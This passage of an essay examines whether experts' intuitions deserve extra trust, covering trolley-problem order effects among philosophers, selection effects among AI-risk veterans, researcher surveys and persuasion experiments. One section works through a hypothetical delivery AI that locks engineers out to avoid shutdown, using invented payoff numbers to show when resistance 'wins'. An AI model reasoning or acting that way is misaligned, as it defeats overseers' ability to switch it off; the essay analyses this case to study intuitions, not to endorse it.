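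Timothy Williamson and others defend the claim that training in philosophy makes intuitions more reliable by comparing philosophy with disciplines such as mathematics, physics and law. Most people have poor intuitions about infinity, for example. Many would say there are fewer even numbers than whole numbers, although the two can be paired off (1 with 2, 2 with 4, 3 with 6 and so on). Nobody trusts mathematicians less because untrained people make this mistake. Williamson concluded that critics of relying on philosophers' intuitions had to show that training works less well in philosophy. He also holds that philosophical thinking differs from other thinking much less than many philosophers suppose. If he is right, the comparison is stronger, but philosophers are also less likely to escape biases that affect everybody else.

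Weinberg, Gonnerman and colleagues (2010), in *Are philosophers expert intuiters?*, replied that practice builds skill only under certain conditions, and that people are not very good at guessing who will develop expertise, or when. They considered whether philosophers might have richer concepts, a command of established theories or a knack for handling hypotheticals, and found no good reason to think that any of these would protect them from the errors in question. Philosophers with a mistaken verdict about Smith meet disagreement from other philosophers, rather than the kind of proof that sooner or later corrects a mathematician's mistaken hunch about infinity.

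Horvath distinguishes two kinds of expertise that philosophers might claim. Mastery means being far better than lay people overall, and immunity means being less influenced by irrelevant factors. A chess master rated 2400 loses to a club player rated 1800 in about 0.6% of games, and a little bias would hardly matter with that much of an advantage. Philosophers' verdicts show no such gap. In one experiment, 84% of philosophers of language and 77% of lay people shared Saul Kripke's verdict on a famous case about what a name refers to, though the gap may be small because the case is easy. The defence could succeed with immunity alone, and experimenters can test for immunity directly.

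### Trolleys and epidemics

In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) gave moral dilemmas to professional philosophers, other academics and people without advanced degrees. The order of the dilemmas changed verdicts by a similar amount in all three groups.

The two researchers then looked for conditions under which expertise would help. Their *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015) reports the answers of 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, 94% of them with PhDs, and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone read two stories in which someone can save five people from a runaway boxcar, but one other person will die. In the "Switch" story, he diverts the boxcar onto a sidetrack where it kills one person. The other story had two versions, each read by half the participants. He either pushes a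 hiker into the boxcar's path ("Push") or pulls a lever that drops a person into its path ("Drop"). Participants rated each action from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad).

Switch was rated 3.2 on average when people read it first and 4.2 when they read it second, a difference of 0.62 of a standard deviation. Ratings of Push changed much less. Only 24% of participants gave Push and Switch the same rating if they read Switch first, compared with 45% if they read Push first. The order effects were about as large among philosophers as among other participants, in a study with a 95% chance of detecting even a small difference between the groups. In one analysis the effect seemed slightly smaller among philosophers, but it appeared larger among specialists in ethics than among other philosophers. Depending on the order, the share who rated the two stories equally went from 26% to 56% among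 the specialists and from 42% to 52% among the other philosophers. That comparison included only 99 specialists, so this gap may be due to chance.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman also tested whether wording affected people's choices. In one story, a disease is expected to kill 800 people. Programme A will save 200 of them, and Programme B has a one-in-four chance of saving all 800 and otherwise saves nobody. In another version, Programme A has the same outcome but is described as leaving 600 people to die. Across this story and a similar one about a nuclear accident, 32% of philosophers chose the gamble when the outcomes were described as people saved, and 79% when they were described as people dying. The figures for the other academics were 43% and 83%.

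Careful readers might take "200 will be saved" to mean at least 200, which would make the safer programme a sensible choice under that wording. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the same wording should then produce the same pattern every time. But responses moved towards an even split when people had just read a similar story with the opposite wording.

The researchers told half the participants to consider other ways of describing each case and made them wait fifteen seconds before answering. These participants took roughly twice as long, but these effects were no smaller among them. Most of the philosophers already knew about trolley problems. One in five claimed expertise on them and two in five said they had already held a stable opinion, but the order effects were no smaller in either group. A philosopher's statement that she knows the problem well and settled her view long ago is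 therefore weak evidence that she is immune to these effects.

### Reactions and considered judgments

In *How not to test for philosophical expertise*, Rini finds such results puzzling. A philosopher who has taught the trolley problem for years could repeat her usual answer, and then the order of the stories would make no difference, even if their order had distorted her intuition when she first encountered them. Rini suspects that the earlier experiments recorded fleeting or unstable reactions rather than the considered judgments on which philosophers try to build theories. She adds that only a minority of philosophers were affected, about 42% in one of the 2012 tests and around a quarter in another team's study of whether verdicts change when people imagine themselves as the actor.

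The 2015 results are a partial answer to Rini, because philosophers who reported stable opinions shifted as much as the rest. Either they didn't consult those opinions or the opinions were less stable than they believed. But Rini also distinguishes having better intuitions from making better use of them, which still matters because philosophers may have the same first reaction as anyone else, then discard it over several months of writing a paper and answering colleagues' objections. A fifteen-second pause reproduces little of that process.

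Other evidence against the reliability of philosophers' intuitions has held up less well. Horvath and Alex Wiegmann repeated the comparison between actors and observers with a large sample and found no sign of the effect in either group. Horvath also discounts a report that the smell of disinfectant influenced philosophers' moral judgments, because similar studies have generally failed to replicate.

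In 2016, the same two researchers tested epistemologists, who specialise in the theory of knowledge, on cases like Gettier's. In a story meant as a clear case of not knowing, only 4% of the epistemologists agreed that a little girl knew the outcome of a coin flip, compared with 34% of lay people. But in another type of case, someone correctly believes he is looking at a barn, though there are fake barns all around that could easily have fooled him. Epistemology textbooks say he doesn't know it is a barn, while the epistemologists who judged such cases said, on average, that he does, as lay people did. The textbook verdict may still be right, but students who learn it shouldn't assume that specialists find it obvious.

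Horvath and Wiegmann wrote five moral stories for a later study, *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, each built around a different known bias. In one, Carl can make a noise that will draw a shark away from five swimmers and towards a fisherman. Participants rated whether he should make the noise, "which will result in" either the five being saved or the fisherman being killed, depending on the version. The change of wording shifted lay people's answers but had no significant effect on moral philosophers' answers. The wording of the epidemic problem did affect the philosophers. Across all five stories, both groups' answers shifted. The philosophers' answers shifted somewhat less, but that difference could be due to chance. The researchers did not correct for running several tests, and they acknowledged that the lay people's result on the shark story would not be significant if they had.

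Philosophers may have a real advantage in some cases, and these experiments do not show that their verdicts are worthless. But the experiments give strong reason not to assume that philosophers are immune to bias, because Horvath and Wiegmann say that nobody can predict by reflection alone where the advantage will appear.

### A bias that one philosopher caught

Egler and Ross defend a narrower claim about philosophers' expertise. They argue that philosophers do many things with thought experiments, including checking why a case produces the reaction it does, and that guarding against each bias takes its own skill. Someone who studies trolley problems may have to guard against an emotional reaction to pushing a person, but that skill would do little to help someone who studies knowledge.

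Their one worked example of success concerns an old argument about perception. A straight stick looks bent when it is half in water. A. J. Ayer and others reasoned that, since the stick isn't bent, the viewer must be directly aware of something else that is. J. L. Austin objected that they had neglected the different implications of "looks", "seems" and "appears". In ordinary speech, "the stick appears bent to her" suggests that she would judge it to be bent unless she knew better. Ayer meant only to describe her visual experience. A reader who takes the phrase in the ordinary way imagines that the viewer is mistaken about the stick, and easily concludes that she isn't aware of the stick at all.

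Researchers later found experimental support for Austin's diagnosis, and found the same implication in "looks", where he had dismissed it. Readers tend to draw the ordinary implication even where the context rules it out. People struggle in a similar way with a riddle in which a boy's father dies in a car crash and the surgeon then says "He's my son". The surgeon is the boy's mother, but the word "surgeon" makes many people think of a man. Egler and Ross conclude that Austin's training in the close study of ordinary language helped him find and avoid a real bias.

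This shows what an individual can achieve with the right method, but it is weak support for trusting a whole profession. Ayer was a trained philosopher too, as were Bertrand Russell and C. D. Broad, who made much the same argument. Fischer, Engelhardt and Herbelot (2022), in *Philosophers' linguistic expertise*, compared academic philosophers with psychology undergraduates. Their results suggest that the philosophers were better at using concepts but about as prone to being misled by a word's most familiar sense when that sense doesn't apply.

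### Arguing for the verdict

Another reply is that the experiments test intuitions, whereas philosophers mostly support their verdicts with reasons. Max Deutsch and Herman Cappelen reread several famous thought experiments and found that their inventors mostly did this. Gettier, for example, pointed out that Smith's belief was true "by the sheerest coincidence", a reason that readers can examine and dispute. Horvath defends this account and thinks philosophers should always argue for their verdicts, even when they have strong intuitions, because an argument is easier to inspect.

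Critics answer that an argument needs premises. Anyone who cites the coincidence must also hold that a person cannot know something that is true by coincidence, and they may accept that premise only because it seems right. Horvath replies that nobody has traced enough of these arguments back to show that they must end in intuition. Some philosophers openly rely on intuition, but nobody knows what proportion of philosophical work relies on it.

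The evidence that philosophers are skilled with arguments is better than the evidence that their intuitions are immune to bias. Schwitzgebel and Cushman mention one study in which philosophers did unusually well on short math problems that invite a wrong first answer, and another in which philosophy graduate students evaluated arguments and evidence better than groups that included schoolteachers. Neither result shows that training produced the skill, since people who reason well may be more likely to study philosophy.

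Skill in argument can also spread an error. In the 2012 experiment, philosophers read the cases and then judged the principle that harming one person as a means of saving others is worse than harming one as a side effect. Rini reports that about two-thirds of philosophers accepted it after reading the cases in one order and fewer than one-third after the reverse, while the order did not affect lay people's acceptance. The philosophers seem to have adjusted their principles to fit verdicts that the order had already distorted. This result did not recur in 2015, when the figures were 59% and 62%. However, in that study philosophers' opinions about another principle, on face-to-face harm, did depend on whether they had read Push or Drop.

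### A verdict about shutdown

Conceptual alignment researchers use a similar method. Imagine that an AI manages a company's deliveries and always does whatever it expects will get the most parcels delivered this month. Engineers plan to switch it off tonight, and the AI could lock them out. Many readers will say at once that it would.

The quick answer leaves out what happens after shutdown and how likely resistance is to succeed. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the AI would deliver 1,000 parcels if it stayed on, and that locking the engineers out has a 60% chance of working. If nobody replaces the AI, it resists, because resisting yields 600 parcels on average and shutdown yields none. Now suppose the engineers will install a replacement tomorrow that delivers 950 parcels, but will cancel the whole project if they catch the AI resisting. The AI lets them switch it off, because complying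 yields 950 parcels and resisting still averages 600. If resistance were certain to succeed, the AI would resist, because it would deliver 1,000 parcels instead of the replacement's 950.

| Step | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| The AI chooses whatever it expects will deliver the most parcels | Stipulated in the story |
| It understands the engineers' plan and could interfere | Stipulated in the story |
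| Resistance delivers more parcels than compliance | Arithmetic, once someone supplies the figures |
| So this AI would resist | Argument from the steps above |
| For most goals and situations, the figures would favour resistance | Partly argument, partly an intuition about which situations are typical |
| The AI systems that companies build would choose in this way | Intuition, with limited help from experiments on present systems |

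Anyone can check the first four steps, whatever they think of their author. A veteran might appeal to tacit knowledge to defend the last two. Those two also require more than most philosophical thought experiments do, because a case that shows an AI could resist shutdown doesn't show that the next one will. Gettier needed only to show that justified true belief without knowledge is possible. The Philosophers' Magazine illustrates how we can know that something is possible with a lecturer who has never held a banana throughout a lecture but knows that he could.

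Austin's lesson about words also applies to AI. A person who wants something usually still wants it the next day and in unfamiliar places. If a researcher says that an AI "wants" parcels delivered, readers may assume the same of the AI, though it may have learned to deliver parcels only in conditions like those of its training. The word "tool" is just as risky, because it suggests something that stays off when its owner switches it off. In Field's survey, people with experience in AI were divided between seeing it as a tool and as an agent, and each group may have drawn its conclusion partly from the word it uses.

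### What would carry over to alignment researchers

None of these experiments tested alignment researchers, so applying the results to them means extrapolating from philosophers. The finding most likely to carry over is that years of training and a sense of having settled the matter do not by themselves make someone's judgments immune to irrelevant influences. The same applies to an engineer who finds it obvious that people could always switch a machine off.

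The sizes of these effects probably don't carry over to AI risk arguments. The order effect in trolley cases may depend on an emotional reaction to pushing someone. A story about parcels is less likely to provoke such a reaction, while a story about human extinction could provoke a stronger one. The experiments also measured shifts within a few minutes, so they give no evidence that the order in which a student meets two cases still influences her ten years later.

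If order effects also shape intuitions about AI risk, shared reading habits would matter a great deal. Schwitzgebel and Cushman randomised the order of their stories, so the shifts partly cancelled out. People who learn about alignment from the same essays may all meet the most alarming cases first, while engineering students usually start with harmless programs. In either group, an order effect would push everyone the same way, and their agreement would look like evidence that their intuitions were right.

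Researchers can test some verdicts about shutdown on real systems, though not yet on a superintelligence, which gives these verdicts a clear advantage over those about trolleys or knowledge. A researcher who predicts which models will resist shutdown, and under what conditions, can be corrected by test results in a way that Gettier could not be about his cases.

A veteran may also struggle to tell which steps in his own reasoning are intuitive. The author who discusses *Forming Impressions* argues that reasoning can determine what people later find intuitive. A researcher who worked through the parcel example carefully fifteen years ago may now find it obvious that the machine would resist. His reaction could rest on a good argument, but it could also rest on an assumption he has forgotten making, such as that nobody would install a replacement. Writing out the steps again would help him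 find any such assumption.

Researchers could test veterans much as they tested philosophers. They could give pessimists, optimists and newcomers the parcel story and a story about a harmless assistant, in random order. Some participants would read that the engineers switch the machine off, and others that the engineers stop it from finishing its work. If order and wording changed veterans' immediate verdicts as much as newcomers', veterans' verdicts would deserve no extra trust for being resistant to such effects. Their written arguments would need a separate test, such as whether veterans notice a missing assumption about the replacement more often than newcomers do.

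## Who takes up the arguments and who stays with them

Any comparison of alignment veterans with newcomers leaves out everyone who heard the arguments and stopped engaging with them. Today's veterans are the people who found the arguments convincing enough to read more and kept going for years. Most people who encounter the same arguments stop much earlier, and researchers rarely ask them afterwards what they think.

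### Four rounds of argument

The economist Philip Trammell described this sorting in a blog post, which Noosphere89 (2025) quotes at length in *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* on LessWrong. Trammell imagines people hearing a first round of arguments for an unusual claim, such as that AI safety is the best use of charitable money, or that Sikhism is true. How compelling each person finds the arguments depends on their real strength plus some random error. Those who find them too weak drop out. The others say why they still object, an advocate answers with a second round, and the process repeats. After a few rounds, most of the people still listening believe the claim, but the later arguments have reached only those who found the earlier ones compelling enough to keep listening.

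Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 people hear a claim argued in four rounds. Two hundred are receptive and accept each round with probability 0.9. The other 800 are doubtful and accept each round with probability 0.3. Anyone who rejects a round leaves.

| | Receptive | Doubtful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hear round one | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Hear round two | 180 | 240 | 420 |
| Hear round three | 162 | 72 | 234 |
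| Hear round four | 146 | 22 | 167 |
| Accept round four | 131 | 6 | 138 |

Some totals are off by one because of rounding. Receptive people are a fifth of the original crowd but 87% of those who hear round four. About 82% of those who hear round four end up convinced, compared with 14% of everyone who started. A visitor who met only this last group could truthfully report that hardly anyone who knows the arguments well rejects them.

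The filter has this effect only if some people are more receptive than others. If all 1,000 people accepted each round with probability 0.42, about 74 would hear round four and 42% of them would accept it, the same share as in round one.

People can be receptive for good reasons. They may already be worried, enjoy speculation, or follow difficult arguments better than most. Noosphere89 thinks the last possibility makes the effect of this selection especially hard to judge. In some fields a few people can see a truth long before the evidence forces everyone else to accept it, so a small group with an extreme view may be far ahead or may just be the people most receptive to it. A passage Noosphere89 quotes gives theoretical physics as a field where this ability is very rare. The speaker thinks machine learning depends less on it, because experiment and engineering have contributed so much to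 the field. If so, a handful of people are somewhat less likely to have understood the danger from arguments that thousands of competent engineers could not follow.

### What one convinced veteran is worth

An outsider wants to know whether the claim is true, and true claims presumably tend to have better arguments. Suppose that if the claim is true, doubtful people accept each round with probability 0.4 instead of 0.3, while receptive people still accept with probability 0.9.

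| | Claim false | Claim true |
|---|---|---|
| Share of everyone who accepts round one | 42% | 50% |
| Share of everyone convinced after four rounds | 14% | 15% |
| Share convinced among those who hear round four | 82% | 77% |

If the claim is true, agreement among the most engaged people is lower, because better arguments keep more doubtful people in the process and some of them still disagree at the end.

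Bayes' rule, in the form that uses odds, says how far each observation should move the outsider:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the observation if the claim is true ÷ its probability if the claim is false)

If the outsider starts at even odds and meets someone who heard round four and accepted it, the ratio is 77 to 82, or 0.94, so the outsider's probability should fall from 50% to about 48%. If the outsider instead plays round one to a random person who accepts it, the ratio is 50 to 42, or 1.19, and the probability should rise to about 54%. One person's response is weak evidence in either case, but responses from many random people add up. If 50 out of 100 random people accept round one, the odds should rise by a factor of about 3.7, which takes the outsider from 50% to 79%.

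The small drop after meeting the veteran depends on the numbers chosen. If the better arguments also raised the receptive group's acceptance rate, from 0.9 to 0.95, then 82% of those who hear round four would be convinced whether or not the claim was true, and the veteran's agreement would be no evidence either way. With other numbers, it would be weak evidence for the claim. An outsider can't tell which case applies without knowing how many people started and why the others left.

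The number of people who remain can be more informative than how much they agree. In the original example, 167 people hear round four if the claim is false and 197 if it is true. Nobody has a comparable count for alignment, because nobody knows how many people read a first essay on the subject and read no further.

Machine learning also selects for certain views, since people who fear neural networks or think they are a dead end seldom make careers of them. Agreement among veteran engineers that there is little to fear therefore deserves to be discounted as much as agreement among people who have spent years on AI risk arguments.

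### Ten steps that nearly everyone accepts

Trammell thinks a long, loosely connected argument is more troubling still. Suppose an argument has ten steps and 90% of people accept each one, independently of the others. Only about 35% will accept all ten (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). The other 65% will drop out at different steps, each rejecting one that 90% of people accept.

A believer who talks to these sceptics one at a time will find that each has an odd objection that almost nobody else shares, and will feel very secure. Yet most people reject the conclusion, and they may be right to. If each of ten steps has a 90% chance of being true, independently of the rest, the whole case has only a 35% chance of being sound.

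This applies to AI risk only to the extent that the case for it is a chain of steps. The forecasters' eight-week debate showed that worried people tend to think survival is the outcome that needs many things to go right. On that view, a long argument for safety would have the same weakness. A commenter on Noosphere89's post also doubted that people stop at one particular step, and suggested that they may hear all the arguments at different speeds and eventually get fed up with the subject. The commenter didn't think this changed the result much.

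Some people leave without judging the argument weak. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (Slate Star Codex, 2019), the blogger Scott Alexander describes reading unorthodox theories of ancient history that all seemed practically proven, though at least some had to be wrong. He concluded that he was gullible about the subject. He did not want to spend thirty years studying the Near East, so he decided to believe the professors of archaeology and ignore arguments against them, even good ones.

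Someone with this policy will leave after round one even if they can't find anything wrong with its arguments. A departure is therefore weaker evidence against a claim than it looks, since the person might have left however good the argument was. The policy is sensible for books claiming that Venus was once a comet, but it is harder to follow for AI, where the most eminent scientists disagree.

### Who writes the arguments

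Selection also affects which arguments exist. Someone who believes AI may kill everyone has a strong reason to spend years making the case and answering objections. A neuroscientist who glances at the case and thinks it absurd goes back to studying the brain. If someone pressed her for her reasons, she would probably give a hasty answer that a veteran of the debate could refute at once. Her answer might be much better if she spent five years on it, but she has no reason to spend that long on a question she finds silly.

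A newcomer who reads both sides will therefore find a large, polished literature arguing for the danger, and scattered replies from critics who mostly overlook that literature. Christian apologetics is similar. Far more people defend Christianity full time than attack it full time, so apologists have a published answer to every common objection, and many of their opponents have never heard of the answers. The side with the larger literature can still be right, as biologists were when they compiled long lists of replies to creationists. But if a newcomer finds that one side has better arguments, that is partly because that side has worked harder on them.

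In a comment on Noosphere89's post, the LessWrong user Raemon replied that bad criticism is itself informative. Raemon had at first held off accepting the case for AI risk because it was complicated and a clever arguer might have made it convincing even if it were false. Over about four years, Raemon read critics, including Robin Hanson, and came to think that they had not understood or addressed the main points, so Raemon gave their dismissal less weight. Raemon added that some critics now engage with most of the real points, but that none has shown that AI isn't extremely risky.

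This reply is fair if critics would have written better criticism had the claim been false. Suppose, with invented figures, that a critic who has spent one afternoon on the subject misses the main point 80% of the time if the danger is real and 70% of the time if it isn't. Each poor reply should then raise a reader's odds that the danger is real by only about a seventh. The reader also has to judge what the main points are, and anyone who has read the arguments for four years has probably learned this from the people who make those arguments.

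Noosphere89 agreed that poor criticism counts as some evidence, but held that selection is so hard to remove that people can get only "a very limited amount of evidence from arguments". That claim is too sweeping. Selection limits what an outsider can learn from other people's reactions to an argument, but it doesn't weaken a counterexample that the outsider can check, such as the loose wire that defeated MIRI's shutdown formula. Selection is a problem for steps that people accept because they seem plausible, and the case for doom has several of those.

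An off-putting manner can strengthen the filter. In an exchange that Noosphere89 reproduces, the writer 1a3orn compares this to email fraud. Fraudsters who claim to be Nigerian princes lose most readers at once, which suits them because those who reply are likely to pay. A movement with one outlandish belief, or an abrasive leader, will likewise drive off most potential critics early and so meet fewer refutations of its other beliefs. This can happen without anyone planning it, and the leader may sincerely conclude that no one can answer him.

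### Researchers who have thought about it little or a lot

Several surveys have asked AI researchers how dangerous they think AI is and how much they know or have thought about the danger. If the filter were the only influence on their answers, worry should rise steeply with engagement.

The largest survey was conducted in 2023 by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, and covered 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. It asked how much they had thought about the social impacts of machines smarter than people, on a scale from "very little" (they could not remember thinking about it) to "a great deal" (it was a particular interest). According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, researchers who had thought about it a lot or a great deal gave a median 9% chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, compared with 5% among those who had thought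 about it little or very little.

Researchers who had thought a lot about the danger put its odds at about 1 to 10, against 1 to 19 for those who had thought less, so they considered it nearly twice as likely. Katja Grace and her co-authors warn that people may think a lot about the subject because it already worries them, in which case the thinking may not have changed their views. Having thought "a lot" also only meant having thought enough to have one's own views, which someone might do in a few weekends.

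The same paper has a more dramatic comparison that is unreliable. In one table, 71% of the researchers who had thought a lot gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance, against 34% of those who had thought little. Another table gives the median answer to that question as 5% in both groups. If 71% of a group answered above 10%, the group's median must also be above 10%, so at least one table is wrong.

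In the journal version, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) still report that people who had thought more gave higher probabilities to extremely bad outcomes. They also found that seniority made little difference, which is some evidence against the idea that long experience of building AI systems makes people either calmer or more alarmed. The difference between LeCun and Hinton therefore doesn't seem to be a general effect of a long career.

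Researchers who had hardly considered the question are useful for another reason: few of them can have answered the survey out of concern about AI risk. Only 15% of the people AI Impacts contacted took part, and critics suspected that worried researchers had been more likely to reply. Paul Christiano estimated the possible effect in the discussion under *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*. Roughly 40% of respondents gave a catastrophe at least a 10% chance. He supposed that worried researchers might be three times as likely to respond, in which case the share among all the researchers would be about 18%, which is much lower but not negligible.

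In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace argues that the real bias is probably far smaller. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", 95% of those who started the survey finished it, and only about a tenth of respondents reported a particular interest in the subject. The median was 5% both for people who had barely thought about the subject and for the whole sample, so committed worriers did not produce that figure.

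Still, a 5% estimate from someone who has never considered the question doesn't show what they think of the arguments. Some participants thought the question was empty. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher in Amsterdam, told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that he regretted taking part because the survey invited speculation about extinction without saying how it would happen. Someone who reacts this way is unlikely to seek further discussion. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that, in another survey, only 3% of researchers named an out-of-control system that threatens human existence as their greatest worry about AI. The two results are compatible, since a person can give extinction a 5% chance and worry more about something more likely.

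Field surveyed 111 people on their familiarity with particular ideas. He writes in the abstract that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but his results show that 21% knew it well or fairly well, so the gap in knowledge was smaller than the abstract suggests. Respondents more familiar with the idea were less inclined to agree that people overstate catastrophic risks, but the correlation was only −0.23, so differences in familiarity go with about 5% of the variation in opinion.

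Some of the differences Field reports look larger. Among people who knew about scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. But only about 25 people knew the term well, so the 15% is around four people. Many of the 25 probably worked in AI safety.

Neither survey shows the steep rise that the four-round example would produce, perhaps because few respondents had got past the equivalent of round two. The surveys also cannot separate the effect of the arguments from self-selection.

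### Giving people arguments they did not choose

An experimenter can avoid some of this by deciding who reads what. Scott Alexander tried this in 2016 with readers of his blog, Slate Star Codex (*AI Persuasion Experiment Results*). He assigned each participant one of five essays by the last digit of their birth date, which is close to random. Four essays argued that AI is dangerous, and the fifth, a control, was about whether we live in a simulation.

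Readers rated their concern about AI risk from 1 to 10. It rose by about half a point on average, and the four essays raised it by similar amounts. Among people with little prior knowledge of the debate, it rose by 0.8 points, which was not clearly different from the rise among everyone else. About two-thirds of the effect remained after a month.

These effects of argument on opinion are real but small, and three things might have inflated them. A commenter pointed out that readers could usually tell whether their essay was meant to persuade them, and might have raised their ratings to be polite to a blogger they liked. Of the 3,627 people who took the first survey, 1,280 didn't return for the second, and another commenter wondered whether they found the topic disagreeable. If so, the follow-up underrepresented people who dislike the topic. The participants also weren't a random sample, since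 only about 2% had never heard of the debate and 60% already knew it fairly well.

Familiarity and concern correlated at 0.47 among these readers, about twice as strongly as in Field's survey. Alexander thought people probably study the subject because they think it matters. Such self-selection could produce a strong link between knowledge and worry even if each essay had only a small effect. But the same pattern would appear if every essay added a little concern and some readers had read fifty. Participants read only one essay, so the experiment could not test whether the effects add up.

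About eight years later, Katja Grace and Nathan Young tested arguments on about 570 Americans, 500 of them in the main round, recruited through an online panel rather than from a blog's community. Grace calls the poll small and scrappy in AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. Each person estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause humanity's extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one of eleven short arguments, rated it and gave a new estimate.

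In the main round, 20% of the 500 people (about 100) raised their estimate, 15% (about 75) lowered it and 65% did not change it. Chance alone would produce a gap that large between the number who raised and the number who lowered their estimate a little more than one time in twenty. The average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points.

One of the eleven arguments was a dummy, introduced as a reason to think AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute a lot to making music. People found it more compelling than most of the real arguments, though it did poorly at raising their estimates of the risk. The argument that many experts are worried raised estimates least of all. A commenter suggested this was because it put the experts' estimate of the chance of extinction at about 5%, and the average participant had started well above that.

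In the first round, each argument came with counterarguments listed below it, and 21 people lowered their estimates while only seven raised them. After Grace and Young removed the counterarguments, estimates rose overall. A commenter on the AI Impacts post proposed adding an answer to each counterargument, which might reverse the result again or cancel out the effect of having the last word. When people haven't studied the subject, which way they move may depend mainly on which side spoke last. That makes the lopsided supply of arguments more important, since the side with more full-time advocates can usually arrange to speak last.

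Field also ran a small experiment in which each participant read one of four passages, assigned at random. Three came from writers worried about powerful technology, including Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook. The fourth was a magazine article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but too little to distinguish from chance. Field suggests that his participants held settled worldviews that a short text could not shift. The experiment was too small to show this. Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 per passage, so it could easily have missed an effect the size of Alexander's.

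In the example with the four rounds, an outsider learned most from people who had not selected themselves. The public poll comes closest to sampling such people, and it gives the case for danger very little support. But people who found an argument about music compelling may not be able to tell a strong argument from a weak one, and in that case their reactions are weak evidence either way. The sceptics in the eight-week forecasting study were much better judges and heard much more, and they barely changed their views, but the organisers had chosen them for their scepticism.

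No experiment has yet taken capable people without strong opinions and had them hear the whole case along with the best replies.

### Belief before expertise

Philosophy of religion has had this problem for much longer. Philosophers who specialise in religion are far more likely to believe in God than other philosophers. A believer can say that the people who know the arguments best accept them. Most other philosophers suspect that the specialists' belief came before their expertise, because a student who already believes in God is more likely to think arguments about God are worth a career. Many of the specialists did believe before they took up the subject.

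Prior belief can also affect how people judge what they read. *Doxastic biases and arguments for religion and other things*, a post on Evolving Thoughts, argues that strongly committed people mark down any argument against their position, even if it is strong and they accept its premises. Theists then decide that people who reject their arguments are reasoning badly, and atheists do the same. Veterans on both sides of the AI dispute also tend to conclude that their opponents can't think clearly about the subject.

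Counting the specialists who believe in God can't separate these influences from the force of the arguments, but a record of who changed their mind would help. Suppose 100 students enter the field, 75 of whom believe in God and 25 of whom don't. Over the next ten years, 15 of the believers lose their faith and one of the unbelievers gains it. Believers are still the majority, with 61 of the 100. But a fifth of the original believers have changed their minds, compared with one in 25 of the unbelievers, so study has mostly moved people away from the majority view.

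Someone who thinks religion is plainly false may never read the better arguments for it, so widespread atheism among philosophers who work on logic or ethics is also weak evidence of how good those arguments are. Similarly, when an engineer rejects the case for AI risk without having read it, the rejection is weak evidence against that case.

The comparison with AI is imperfect because children absorb religion from their families years before they can judge an argument for it, whereas most alignment veterans met the idea of dangerous AI as teenagers or adults. Yudkowsky set out to build a general AI before he reached the conclusion he now defends. Prior belief may therefore explain less about alignment than about the philosophy of religion. But a taste for arguments about the far future, or a habit of taking strange conclusions seriously, could have much the same effect, and few surveys measure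 either.

### Following the people who leave

Alexander's two surveys were a month apart, which seems to be the longest anyone has followed the effect of these arguments on the same readers. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel spans a longer period, but its members were forecasting AI progress, not learning about alignment. The only evidence for the ten or twenty years that veterans talk about is their own recollections, and people who have changed their minds often misremember what they used to think.

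Those who studied the arguments and then drifted away have left even less of a record. One of the few detailed accounts is *How I failed to form views on AI safety*, by a writer in Finland who belonged to a local effective altruism group, read a good deal online, attended a virtual conference and took part in a safety course run from Cambridge, but still formed no firm view. A survey of alignment researchers would miss this outcome, which is neither acceptance nor rejection, and one account can't show how common it is. A few well-known researchers have publicly changed sides, but they are also the ones most likely to write about it.

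A useful study would record newcomers' estimates of the chance of catastrophe at the start and for years afterward, including the estimates of those who leave. Suppose 100 people start a safety course with an average estimate of 20%, and five years later the 40 who work in the field average 40%. If those 40 averaged 38% on the first day, while the other 60 averaged 8%, nearly all the difference was there from the start. If they began at 20% like everyone else, something changed their minds in the meantime, and comparing them with the 60 who left would help separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of staying. If those who left studied the same material and also rose to about 35%, the material probably changed their minds. If they stayed at 20%, either later arguments or the company of other researchers raised the estimates of those who stayed, or the people who grew worried were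 the ones who stayed.

A fellowship with more good applicants than places could measure its own effect if it chose among them by lottery. Those who won and those who lost would start out, on average, equally interested and equally worried, so any later gap between them would be due to the fellowship. The organisers would need to keep in touch with those who lost and ask both groups to predict whether the same events would happen by set dates. They could then check whether the fellows had become more accurate as well as more worried.

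## Commitment after years of investment

Someone who works on AI risk for ten years gives up other careers, makes public predictions and often asks other people for money, and someone who builds AI systems for that long makes similar investments. Psychologists have described two ways these investments could harden a view regardless of the facts. In escalation of commitment, people put more into a failing course of action because they chose it. In belief perseverance, people keep a belief after the evidence that produced it has been discredited.

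### Putting more into a failing choice

Barry Staw ran the classic experiment on escalation in 1976. He asked business students to imagine running the finances of a company with falling earnings. Some chose which of two divisions, consumer or industrial products, would get an extra $10 million for development, while others read that someone else had chosen. All then saw five years of invented results in which the chosen division had either recovered or kept losing money. They then divided another $20 million between the two divisions. Students whose own choice had failed gave that division about $13 million on average, while the other groups gave the previously chosen division about $9 million.

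Other researchers have had trouble reproducing this. In *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021) used Staw's story with 365 Polish speakers, about one and a half times his sample, and found no escalation. Participants put more money into whichever division was doing better. However, the replication did not include Staw's request that students who made the first choice write a brief justification of it. This omission matters if defending a choice helps commit people to it, and veterans on both sides of the AI dispute have defended their choices in writing for years.

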